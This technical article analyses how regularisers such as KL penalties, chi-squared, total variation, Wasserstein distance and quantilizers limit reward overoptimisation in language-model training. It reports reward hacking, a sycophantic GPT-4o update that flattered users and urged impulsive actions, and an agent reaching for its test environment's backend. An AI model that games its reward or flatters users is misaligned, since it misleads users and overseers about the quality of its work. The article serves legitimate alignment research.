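# Regularisers against proxy-reward overoptimisation: alternatives to KL divergence

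## Proxy rewards, overoptimisation and the KL penalty

Reward overoptimisation occurs when a machine learning system trained on a measurable reward keeps scoring higher while its behaviour gets worse by the standard its designers care about. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers of language models usually guard against it by penalising the model for moving away from a trusted earlier version, with the distance usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Researchers have proposed replacements including quantilizers, which cap how much more likely training may make any one action, and penalties based on the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how different two outcomes are.

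A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which a system acts. For a language model, it is a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt. Training starts from a *base policy*, π0, which some papers call the reference policy. The *true reward*, V, is what the designers want, but it cannot be observed directly during training. Training instead maximises a *proxy reward*, U, such as a score from another model or the result of an automatic test. The *reward error* is the proxy minus the true reward, X = U − V, so a response with a large positive error gets a higher score than it should. *Overoptimisation* means raising the average of U so far that the average of V falls. *Reward hacking* is overoptimisation in which the system exploits a flaw in the proxy. A *regulariser* is any penalty or constraint that limits how training may change the policy.

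In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are a reasonable proxy because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Offline evaluations looked good and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, though some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. Because OpenAI made several changes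 at once, the episode does not show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data alone.

In a later case, OpenAI found the error in the reward itself. Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins increasingly often, and *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, outputs containing either word tended to score higher on that reward than outputs for the same problem with neither, so the error was a small bonus for using these words. The habit also spread to responses outside the Nerdy setting, where the reward did not apply.

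### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Much of the research on overoptimisation concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages that *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) outlines. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on human demonstrations, and a frozen copy of the result typically serves as the base policy. Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, a network that gives each response a single score. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer response a to response b with probability 1/(1 + exp(U(b) − U(a))), where U is a response's score, so a larger gap in score means a more certain preference. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning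 algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

The proxy is the reward model, which developers fit to a finite set of comparisons and then optimise against as though it were the goal. Wang, Liu and Blanchet point out in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that optimisation compounds the difficulty because it changes which responses the language model writes, and so where the reward model has to extrapolate.

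For tasks such as mathematics, developers often replace the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer against a known one. This rule-based reward is also a proxy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) classes learned reward models, rule-based checks and language-model judges as proxy rewards. For example, a rule-based reward for mathematics often includes a term for correct formatting, and a model can learn to concentrate on the format.

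### The KL-penalised objective

The KL divergence of the trained policy from the base policy is the average, under the trained policy, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

KL(π‖π0) = E_π[log(π(y)/π0(y))]

The likelihood ratio π(y)/π0(y) is the probability of response y after training divided by its probability before. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows when the trained policy puts a lot of probability on responses that were rare under the base policy. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Training with a KL penalty then means choosing π to maximise

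E_π[U(y)] − β·KL(π‖π0)

where the penalty coefficient β sets the weight of caution against proxy reward. The problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(U(y)/β)/Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Lambert derives the solution briefly in *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives U(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β·log Z. Substituting this for U turns the objective into β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is at most zero and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique solution. The formula holds for both learned and rule-checked rewards, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, although practical algorithms only approximate the objective.

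Under this solution, training multiplies the odds of one response against another by exp(ΔU/β), where ΔU is the difference between their proxy rewards. A difference of β multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a difference of 10β multiplies them by about 22,000. As β grows, the policy approaches π0, and as β shrinks towards zero, it concentrates on the responses with the highest proxy reward. The penalty does not rule out any response that the base policy could produce, which matters most when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common than any exponential decay allows.

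Developers cannot sum over every possible response, so they estimate the divergence from samples by subtracting the base policy's log-probability for each token from the trained policy's. In RLHF they traditionally subtract this estimate from the reward, but in GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares each response with others drawn for the same prompt, they add it directly to the training loss, as the 2025 edition of the same textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. One common estimator has extremely high variance when the divergence is large, which means it is least reliable when the policy has drifted furthest from the base policy, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding agent from the company Cursor.

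A hard limit on KL divergence maximises E_π[U] subject to KL(π‖π0) ≤ K, for a fixed K. Whenever the limit binds, the solution has the same exponential form as the penalised solution for some value of β, so both methods choose from the same family of policies. A binding limit fixes the policy's distance from π0, whereas under a penalty the designer fixes β and the distance depends on the rewards. If every proxy reward becomes ten times larger, a penalised policy moves as though β had fallen to a tenth of its value, while a policy under a binding limit stays where it was. A flaw in the proxy with a high enough score can therefore outweigh the penalty at any fixed β, but it cannot push the policy past a hard limit.

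### The experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Measuring overoptimisation directly would require a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. For each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

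They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling: draw n responses from the base policy and keep the one with the highest proxy reward, which moves the policy by log n − (n − 1)/n nats. With either method the proxy score kept climbing as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with these curves:

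- best-of-n sampling: d·(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

In both formulas, a describes the initial gain and b the decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies gave smaller values of b, and so higher peaks. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

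Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would have. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score, so it widened the gap between them. The researchers warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for a similar amount of optimisation, and concluded that KL is a poor measure for comparing methods. Their design leaves out the error that arises when the labels people give differ from what they really want.

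*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. At least one newer experiment also supports the doubt about the KL penalty. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model against a judge model, with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A stronger judge then scored the results, and reward hacking was similar at every weight.

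In a larger follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how large a KL budget a given amount of preference data can support. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of the budget K and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The budget should therefore grow only as fast as that logarithm. A larger budget risks overoptimisation, and a smaller one gives up some of the gain the data could support.

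Aouad and colleagues' measurements clearly rule out faster growth. For the smallest proxy, with noiseless labels and best-of-n sampling, the square-root-logarithm curve explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold reward, against 80.3% for a plain square root and 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain for that model. Tests on the two larger proxies favoured the square root of the logarithm. The study reweighted or selected responses from the base policy and did not train a new policy by reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how well the rule applies to ordinary training.

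### Where developers still use the penalty

According to Lambert, KL to a reference policy remains the most popular regulariser in RLHF, and most implementations used it as of 2026. Where rules check the rewards, some developers keep the penalty and others drop it. *MiMo* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from Xiaomi, reports that training stayed stable without the penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model, also removes it, calls this common practice and reports no overoptimisation as a result. All five training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) also went without a KL term. The reward itself provided some of the protection in those runs, since a model that tried to reach the backend of its test environment in the tool-use tasks received a negative score.

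Others keep the penalty or tune it by subject. The coding agent Composer 2 was trained with one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength varies by domain, and that for mathematics a weak penalty or none at all can give better results. One reason to drop the penalty is that it slows training and holds the model near its starting point. A rule that checks a final answer probably also leaves less room for error than a learned score. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping the penalty is riskier when the reward comes from a reward model or a language model acting as a judge.

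Rule-checked rewards can still be hacked, and a KL penalty does not reliably prevent it. On a coding version of Countdown, a number puzzle, *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports hacking rates above 96% for every variant that combined supervised fine-tuning with KL-regularised reinforcement learning. The paper's explanation is that hacked programs can reuse many of the tokens and local patterns of honest ones, so their divergence stays low. The penalty can also make results worse. In a controlled experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a model trained without the penalty hacked less than its base policy, but raising β to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. Among the answers the checker accepts, a KL penalty holds the model to the base policy's mix of right and wrong ones, which helps only if that mix is better than the one training would reach without the penalty.

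Evidence on the other side comes from agents that operate graphical interfaces, where rules can verify only part of the behaviour. In *GUI-Libra* (2026), removing a small KL penalty made the policy's outputs much less varied, a sign of premature collapse. With the penalty, scores on stored data also predicted success on live tasks better.

Even without a KL penalty, common algorithms constrain training by clipping each update so that the policy cannot move far from its own recent version. Clipping slows the drift from the base policy but does not stop it. Gao and colleagues noticed that clipping seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and did not know why.

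### A three-answer example

The effect of the KL penalty is easy to calculate in a small invented example. A model can give an ordinary answer (O), a good answer (G) or a hack (H), which gets a high proxy reward but does real harm.

| Answer | Base probability | Proxy reward U | True reward V | Reward error X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 9.9% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| H | 0.1% | 10 | −5 | 15 |

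The numbers are invented to show how the regularisers differ and are not evidence about real systems. The proxy exactly matches the true reward for O and G but is badly wrong for a rare third answer. The base policy has an average true reward of 0.099 × 1 + 0.001 × (−5) = 0.094, compared with 1 for a policy that always gives the good answer.

Under a KL penalty the trained policy follows the exponential formula. The weights of the three answers before normalisation are 0.9 for O, 0.099·exp(1/β) for G and 0.001·exp(10/β) for H, which gives these results:

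| β | O | G | H | Average U | Average V | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.109 | 0.094 | 0 |
| 16 | 89.4% | 10.5% | 0.19% | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.0005 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 11.8% | 0.72% | 0.189 | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 74.3% | 13.5% | 12.2% | 1.36 | −0.48 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 3.9% | 1.2% | 95.0% | 9.51 | −4.74 | 6.4 |
| towards 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 | −5 | 6.9 |

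The best KL coefficient β is close to 16, and it raises the true reward only from 0.094 to about 0.095. When β is below roughly 8.8, the trained policy is worse than the base policy, and the true reward approaches −5 as the penalty weakens further. Across the table, average proxy reward rises as the penalty weakens.

This happens because the weighting is exponential in the proxy reward. Doubling the odds of G against O requires exp(1/β) = 2, and the same β multiplies the odds of H against O by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The hack then makes up about 48% of answers. Any β that strongly favours the good answer favours the hack far more. Replacing the penalty with a hard KL limit does not help, because the resulting policies come from the same family, and the best limit in this example is about 0.0005 nats.

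## What each distance assumes about errors in the reward

Because the reward error is X = U − V, the effect of training on the true reward splits into two parts:

E_π[V] − E_π0[V] = (E_π[U] − E_π0[U]) − (E_π[X] − E_π0[X])

The gain in true reward equals the gain in proxy reward minus the rise in average error. In the three-answer example, training with a KL penalty at β = 2 raises the average proxy reward by 1.25 and the average error by 1.82, so the true reward falls by 0.57. Designers can measure the gain in proxy reward but not the rise in error. A regulariser protects the true reward if it bounds that rise, which it can do only under some assumption about X. An error that is the same for every response does no harm, because training cannot change its average.

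Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, call the error the "preference residual" and give a formula that shows when it matters. Write w for the likelihood ratio. Averaging X under the trained policy is the same as averaging w·X under the base policy, and w itself averages 1 under the base policy. The rise is therefore a covariance:

E_π[X] − E_π0[X] = Cov_π0(w, X)

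The paper states the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, but these steps work for any policy that gives only responses the base policy could give. Even large errors are harmless if they are unrelated to how training changes the probabilities of responses. Errors do harm when training makes overrated responses more likely relative to the rest. A KL penalty tends to allow this because w, the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the base policy, then grows exponentially with the proxy reward U, which includes the error X.

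The same formula holds with V in place of X. A designer with a trusted judge could therefore score a sample of base-policy responses and estimate the gain in true reward before training, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest choosing between reward models this way. When they tested the estimator, using one reward for both training and evaluation, it usually settled within 1,000 responses per prompt, though more slowly for small β. The estimator can miss rare errors. In the three-answer example, a sample of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing no hack.

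### Two families of distance

Most of the distances in this field belong to one of two families. An *f-divergence* is the average, under the base policy, of a function of the likelihood ratio:

D_f(π‖π0) = E_π0[f(w)]

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero when the policies are identical. Choosing f(t) = t·log t gives the KL divergence, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, χ². Choosing f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives the *total variation distance*, TV, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one policy into the other. Some papers leave out the ½, which doubles the TV distance.

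An *integral probability metric* (IPM) starts from a class G of functions on the responses and takes the largest difference in average value that any of them shows:

d_G(π, π0) = sup over g in G of |E_π[g] − E_π0[g]|

If G contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the result is total variation. If G contains every function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between responses, the result is the *Wasserstein distance*, W1. Equivalently, W1 is the smallest possible total of probability moved times distance moved when turning one distribution into the other. When the outcomes are numbers on a line, W1 is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves.

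Total variation is both an integral probability metric and a φ-divergence. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) proved in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* that it is the only non-trivial distance that is both, up to a constant factor.

An f-divergence depends only on likelihood ratios and ignores which responses resemble each other, so the matching assumptions concern the range, variance or tails of the error X. With an IPM, the assumption is that X/c belongs to the class G for some constant c > 0. The average error can then, by definition, rise by at most c·d_G.

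### Five bounds on the rise in error

Statisticians call results of this kind change-of-measure inequalities. *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2020) gives versions for several f-divergences. The five inequalities below cover the main regularisers.

**Total variation.** If X always lies within a range of width M, moving one unit of probability from any response to any other raises the average error by at most M, so the total rise is at most M·TV. The assumption is simple but hard to guarantee. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) points out that reward models usually end in a linear layer, so their scores are unbounded. Clipping the scores bounds U, but it bounds X only if V is bounded too. Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that X can grow without limit even when a reward model trained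 on comparisons reaches the lowest possible training loss, because a comparison records which response is better but not by how much.

**Wasserstein.** Suppose instead that the error X changes by at most L per unit of distance between responses. Moving probability from one response to another then raises the average error by at most L times the probability moved times the distance between them. Adding up the moves in the plan with the smallest total probability-weighted distance gives the bound L·W1. Errors can be arbitrarily large on distant responses, provided they build up gradually. The bound becomes useless when a response nearly identical to a good one gets a badly wrong score.

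**Chi-squared.** A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, and the variance of w under the base policy is exactly χ². The rise is therefore at most sd(X)·√χ², where sd(X) is the standard deviation of the error under the base policy. This bound holds for any error with finite variance. Agrawal and Horel (2020), in *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics*, derive it from a more general theorem and identify it as the classical Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound.

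**KL.** The solution of the KL-penalised problem shows that no policy can push E_π[U] − β·KL above β·log Z, where Z is the base policy's average of exp(U/β). The same is true of any other function in place of U. Using the error minus its base average gives, for every β > 0,

E_π[X] − E_π0[X] ≤ β·KL + β·log E_π0[exp((X − E_π0[X])/β)]

The last term is finite only if large errors are rare enough. X is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ if log E_π0[exp(t·(X − E_π0[X]))] is at most σ²t²/2 for every t, which roughly means that its tails are as thin as a bell curve's. The right-hand side is then at most β·KL + σ²/(2β), and minimising this over β gives σ·√(2·KL).

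Mroueh proves this inequality for the reward and uses it to explain why the proxy reward in experiments such as those of Gao and colleagues grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. If the proxy reward and its error are both sub-Gaussian, the bounds on possible gain and possible damage have the same form. For somewhat thicker (sub-gamma) tails, Mroueh's bound has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence itself.

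A theorem of Agrawal and Horel implies that the bound σ·√(2·KL) holds for every policy exactly when X is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, so the sub-Gaussian condition is necessary. They also show that if the average of exp(t·X) is infinite for every t on one side of zero, as it is for heavy-tailed errors, no function of the KL divergence can limit how far the average error moves in both directions.

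**A cap on the likelihood ratio.** If the new policy makes no response more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does, and the proxy never underrates a response (X ≥ 0), then E_π[X] = E_π0[w·X] ≤ E_π0[X]/q. The average error is therefore at most 1/q times its average under the base policy. Quantilizers, which sample from the best fraction q of the base policy's actions, obey this cap, and a later section covers the proof that they are optimal under it. If the proxy sometimes underrates responses, the same argument limits the average overrating, with every negative error counted as zero.

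| Distance | Assumption about X | Rise in average X is at most | What breaks the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | lies within a range of width M | M·TV | an unbounded error |
| Wasserstein | changes by at most L per unit of distance | L·W1 | a large error right beside an accurate score |
| Chi-squared | has finite variance under the base policy | sd(X)·√χ² | tails so heavy that the variance is infinite |
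| KL | is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ | σ·√(2·KL) | tails thicker than a bell curve's |
| Likelihood ratio at most 1/q | is never negative | (1/q − 1)·E_π0[X] | a base policy whose average error is already large |

Three of these pairings appeared earlier in research on imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations without being given a reward. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, describe a method that looks for the reward on which the expert most outscores the agent, then trains the agent to close the gap. The restriction on the reward determines which distance the agent ends up minimising:

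| Restriction on the learned reward r | Resulting distance from the expert |
|---|---|
| between −R and R | 2R·TV |
| changes by at most K per unit of distance | K·W1 |
| pays a penalty of α·r² | χ²/(4α) |

If we replace the expert with the base policy and the learned reward with the reward error, we get a worst-case interpretation of regularisation, in which the distance measures the most damage that any error allowed by the assumption could do. Garg and colleagues report that all three choices worked well for imitation, but that is not evidence about overoptimisation.

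### Weaker assumptions and larger penalties

Three of the assumptions are nested. An error within a range of width M is always sub-Gaussian with σ at most M/2, and a sub-Gaussian error always has a standard deviation of at most σ. Chi-squared therefore covers every case that KL covers and more, and KL covers every case that total variation covers. However, the distances that rely on weaker assumptions grow faster as the policy moves.

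Best-of-n sampling shows how much faster chi-squared grows than KL. Mroueh gives formulas for the largest value each divergence can take. For n = 1,000, these values are about 0.99 for total variation, 5.9 for KL and 499 for chi-squared, although no response becomes more than 1,000 times as likely. The corresponding ceilings on the rise in error are 0.99·M, 3.4·σ and 22·sd(X). Which ceiling is lowest depends on how the error X is distributed. If X follows a bell curve, σ equals sd(X) and the KL ceiling is much lower than the chi-squared one. If X is usually zero but on rare occasions huge, σ can be many times sd(X), and the chi-squared ceiling can be lower.

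Close to the base policy, the choice between KL and chi-squared makes little difference to the distance. *Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory* (2024) notes that f-divergences behave like chi-squared when the two distributions are similar, which for KL means that 2·KL is close to χ². In the three-answer example at β = 16, 2·KL is 0.0009 and χ² is 0.0011. The two differ widely once some response has become many times more likely than it was under the base policy. At β = 2, where the hack has become 122 times as likely, 2·KL is 0.98 and χ² is 14.8.

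The bounds also show how large a penalty coefficient has to be. If the average error can rise by at most M·TV, then any policy that beats the base policy on E_π[U] − M·TV has a higher true reward, and the same holds for L·W1. For KL, the intermediate step in the derivation implies that if the penalised objective, E_π[U] − β·KL, improves by more than σ²/(2β), the true reward must improve too. These coefficients can be too large to be useful. With M = 15 in the example, each unit of probability moved from the ordinary answer to the good one raises E_π[U] by 1 and the penalty by 15, so the best policy under that penalty is the base policy.

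### Responses the base policy never gives

The *support* of a policy is the set of responses to which it gives positive probability. If the trained policy gives positive probability to a response outside the base policy's support, the likelihood ratio divides by zero. For such responses, the full definition in Agrawal and Horel adds their total probability under the trained policy times the limit of f(t)/t as t grows. For KL, f(t)/t is log t, and for chi-squared it is approximately t for large t, so both divergences become infinite. For total variation the limit is ½, so the distance never exceeds 1. Sriperumbudur and colleagues use a simpler convention under which every f-divergence is infinite in this case.

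The Wasserstein distance stays finite as long as the distances between responses do. *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two other divergences, using the example of a model naming the animal in a picture of a small cat. The base policy favours "cat", one trained policy favours "kitten" and another favours "table". The KL divergence is infinite for both trained policies. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, an f-divergence that stays finite off the support, is the same for both. Of the three, only the Wasserstein distance is smaller for the "kitten" policy than for the "table" policy, because "kitten" is closer to "cat".

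Ordinary language models give every token some positive probability, so in practice their KL divergence becomes large but not infinite. The difference between large and infinite matters more for systems that choose a single action, or when developers cut off unlikely tokens during sampling.

KL and chi-squared rely on sd(X) and σ, which describe the error only under the base policy, so an infinite penalty is reasonable for a policy that produces responses the base policy never does. M and L have to hold for all responses, including those. Agrawal and Horel prove that an f-divergence that stays finite off the support cannot limit the rise of an unbounded error, and that no such limit can depend on the variance alone. Switching from KL to Jensen–Shannon to avoid infinities therefore brings back the need for a bounded error.

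The Wasserstein distance suits problems where similarity between outcomes matters more than exactly matching likelihoods (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*). It penalises a new phrasing of a familiar answer only slightly. But the bound depends on L being right for responses that nobody has sampled from the base policy, where designers have the least evidence.

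### The bounds in the three-answer example

In the example only the hack has an error, of 15. All five assumptions hold, as the first four must whenever there are only finitely many distinct answers, so the regularisers differ only in their constants:

- The range M is 15.
- The average error under the base policy is 0.015, and the error is never negative.
- The standard deviation is 0.47.
- The smallest σ that works is about 4.0, more than eight times the standard deviation, because the error is rare and large.
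- L depends on how far the hack is from the other answers. If it is 10 units from both, L is 1.5. If it is only 0.1 units from the good answer, L is 150.

The next table compares the bounds for the KL-trained policy at β = 2 with those for a policy that moves ten percentage points of probability from the ordinary answer to the good one and leaves the hack's probability unchanged. In the Wasserstein row, the ordinary and good answers are 1 unit apart, and the hack is 10 units from both.

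| | KL penalty, β = 2 | Ten points moved from O to G |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in proxy reward | 1.25 | 0.10 |
| Actual rise in average error | 1.82 | 0 |
| Total variation bound | 2.36 | 1.50 |
| Wasserstein bound | 1.88 | 0.15 |
| Chi-squared bound | 1.82 | 0.16 |
| KL bound | 3.98 | 1.21 |
| Likelihood-ratio bound | 1.82 | 0.015 |

For the harmful policy, every bound exceeds the gain in proxy reward, so none wrongly guarantees an improvement. The chi-squared bound is almost exact because the likelihood ratio is large only where the error is large. For the harmless policy, only the likelihood-ratio bound is below the gain. It guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.085, and the actual rise is 0.10. The other bounds are larger because they also cover the case where the good answer is the overrated one. The guarantee requires knowing the average error under the base policy, here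 0.015, which a designer would have to estimate or assume.

A larger distance need not mean a worse policy, because a distance only limits how much harm an error of the assumed kind could do. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the ordinary answer to the good one gives a KL divergence of 0.045, a χ² of 0.11 and a total variation of 0.10. The KL-trained policy at β = 5 is closer to the base policy on all three measures (0.010, 0.042 and 0.025), yet its true reward is lower than the base policy's. The policy that always gives the good answer has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the base policy and the highest possible true reward.

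Distance is also a poor guide to how much proxy reward a policy gains, as the results of Gao and colleagues suggested. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the reward that different methods reached with the highest reward achievable at each KL divergence, on two tasks: summarising posts and responding safely to harmful prompts. Best-of-n sampling came close to this maximum throughout, while three common training algorithms fell well short of it at every divergence tested. A KL budget that is reasonable for one method may therefore be too loose or too tight for another.

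## How a KL penalty can fail

The KL bound on the rise in average error holds only when the error has thin tails. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. KL divergence also measures distance from the base policy even if that policy is untrustworthy. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study a base policy that is only a learned imitation of people the designers trust.

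### High proxy reward at almost no KL

The proxy reward U is heavy-tailed under the base policy if, for every a > 0, exp(a·t)·P(U > t) grows without limit as t grows. This happens, for example, when P(U > t) is 1/t². Kwa and colleagues prove that if U is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the base policy below ε.

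To construct such a policy, we choose a high threshold t and a constant c. We multiply the probabilities of all responses that score above t by the same factor, so that together they make up a share c/t of the total, and scale the rest down slightly. Responses above the threshold now add at least (c/t)·t = c to the average. The KL divergence is at most (c/t)·log(1/P(U > t)). With a heavy tail, for any a > 0, log(1/P(U > t)) is below a·t once t is large enough. The divergence is then below a·c, and because this holds for every a > 0, it tends to zero as t grows.

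For example, let the base chance of exceeding t be 1/t² and let c = 10:

| Threshold t | Base chance of exceeding t | New chance | Likelihood ratio above t | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 10,000,000 | 0.00015 |

The average proxy reward rises by about 20 in every row because, with this tail, the average score above t is 2t. If the reward were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.0105 nats could raise the average by at most 0.145.

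The reward term can therefore grow without limit while the penalty shrinks to zero, so the KL-penalised objective has no maximum for any β. In the exact solution, the normalising constant Z is infinite.

The construction also works for language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. We can reweight whole responses according to their scores, then set the probability of each next token to its frequency among the reweighted responses that begin with the same tokens. A model with these probabilities produces exactly the reweighted distribution, so its divergence over whole responses is the same.

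If the true reward V has light tails, a KL divergence near zero keeps V's average close to its value under the base policy. The proxy reward can then be arbitrarily high with no gain in true reward, which Kwa and colleagues call *catastrophic Goodhart*. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post that grew into the paper, objected that ending up where one started is not a catastrophe. One author replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network completely loses an earlier skill. The author added that if alignment training yields no more true reward than the base model did, the model is no more aligned than before.

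### Whether training would find these policies

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not reach them, because the optimiser would have to sample extreme responses that the base policy rarely produces. In the last row of the table, the base policy produces a response above the threshold once in a trillion attempts. The policies are also hard to detect, since they behave like the base policy almost all the time. The forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* at first called it impossible to tell the two apart from their actions. A reader pointed out that training would have to sample some of the extreme responses, whose scores would stand out. The author then changed "impossible" to "difficult" and said the main worry was future training methods that people cannot inspect so easily.

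Kwa and colleagues also caution that low-KL policies are only one family of policies that score well. Under a fixed penalty, they think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence both grow without limit, and the true reward might then grow too. The outcome depends on what the highest-scoring responses are like. In the three-answer example, suppose the hack has a proxy reward of 10,000 instead of 10 and a base probability of 1 in 100 million, with the same true reward of −5. A policy that hacks 0.1% of the time raises the average proxy reward by 10, with a KL divergence of 0.0105 nats and a drop of about 0.005 in true reward. But the KL-penalised optimum at β = 16 hacks practically always, so its true reward is −5.

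Keeping this hack below half of all answers requires a β above about 543, and at that value training raises the odds of the good answer over the ordinary one by only 0.2%. For a hack that scores 1,000,000 and has a base probability of 1 in a trillion, the threshold is about 36,000. A heavy-tailed reward has no highest score, so no fixed β is large enough to keep every such hack below half of all answers.

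A hard KL limit of 0.0105 nats would restrict the first of these rarer hacks to 0.1% of answers. The harm would be small, but the hack would use nearly all of the allowed KL, and the good answer would hardly become more likely. Kwa and colleagues expect KL limits in general to have much the same effect. They imagine a system that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it hacks and how severe the hacks are. More severe hacks raise the proxy reward without adding KL. Once the average proxy reward is large, lowering the quality of ordinary responses frees up more KL than hacking less often would. They also consider training on a bounded function of the average proxy reward, minus a KL penalty. Extra reward soon adds almost nothing to this objective, so every near-optimal policy has near-zero divergence from the base policy and earns about the same true reward.

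The theorem does not apply if the reward is bounded, for example by clipping the reward of each response. But clipping can distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose actual profits are heavy-tailed. Clipped rewards would penalise a ruinous loss no more than a large one. A bounded reward also does not guarantee that the KL penalty works well. In the original three-answer example, no score exceeds 10, yet even the best β gains almost nothing.

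### Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average true reward of the KL-penalised optimum grows without limit as β falls towards zero, provided that X and V are independent under the base policy, both have light tails, and V has no upper limit.

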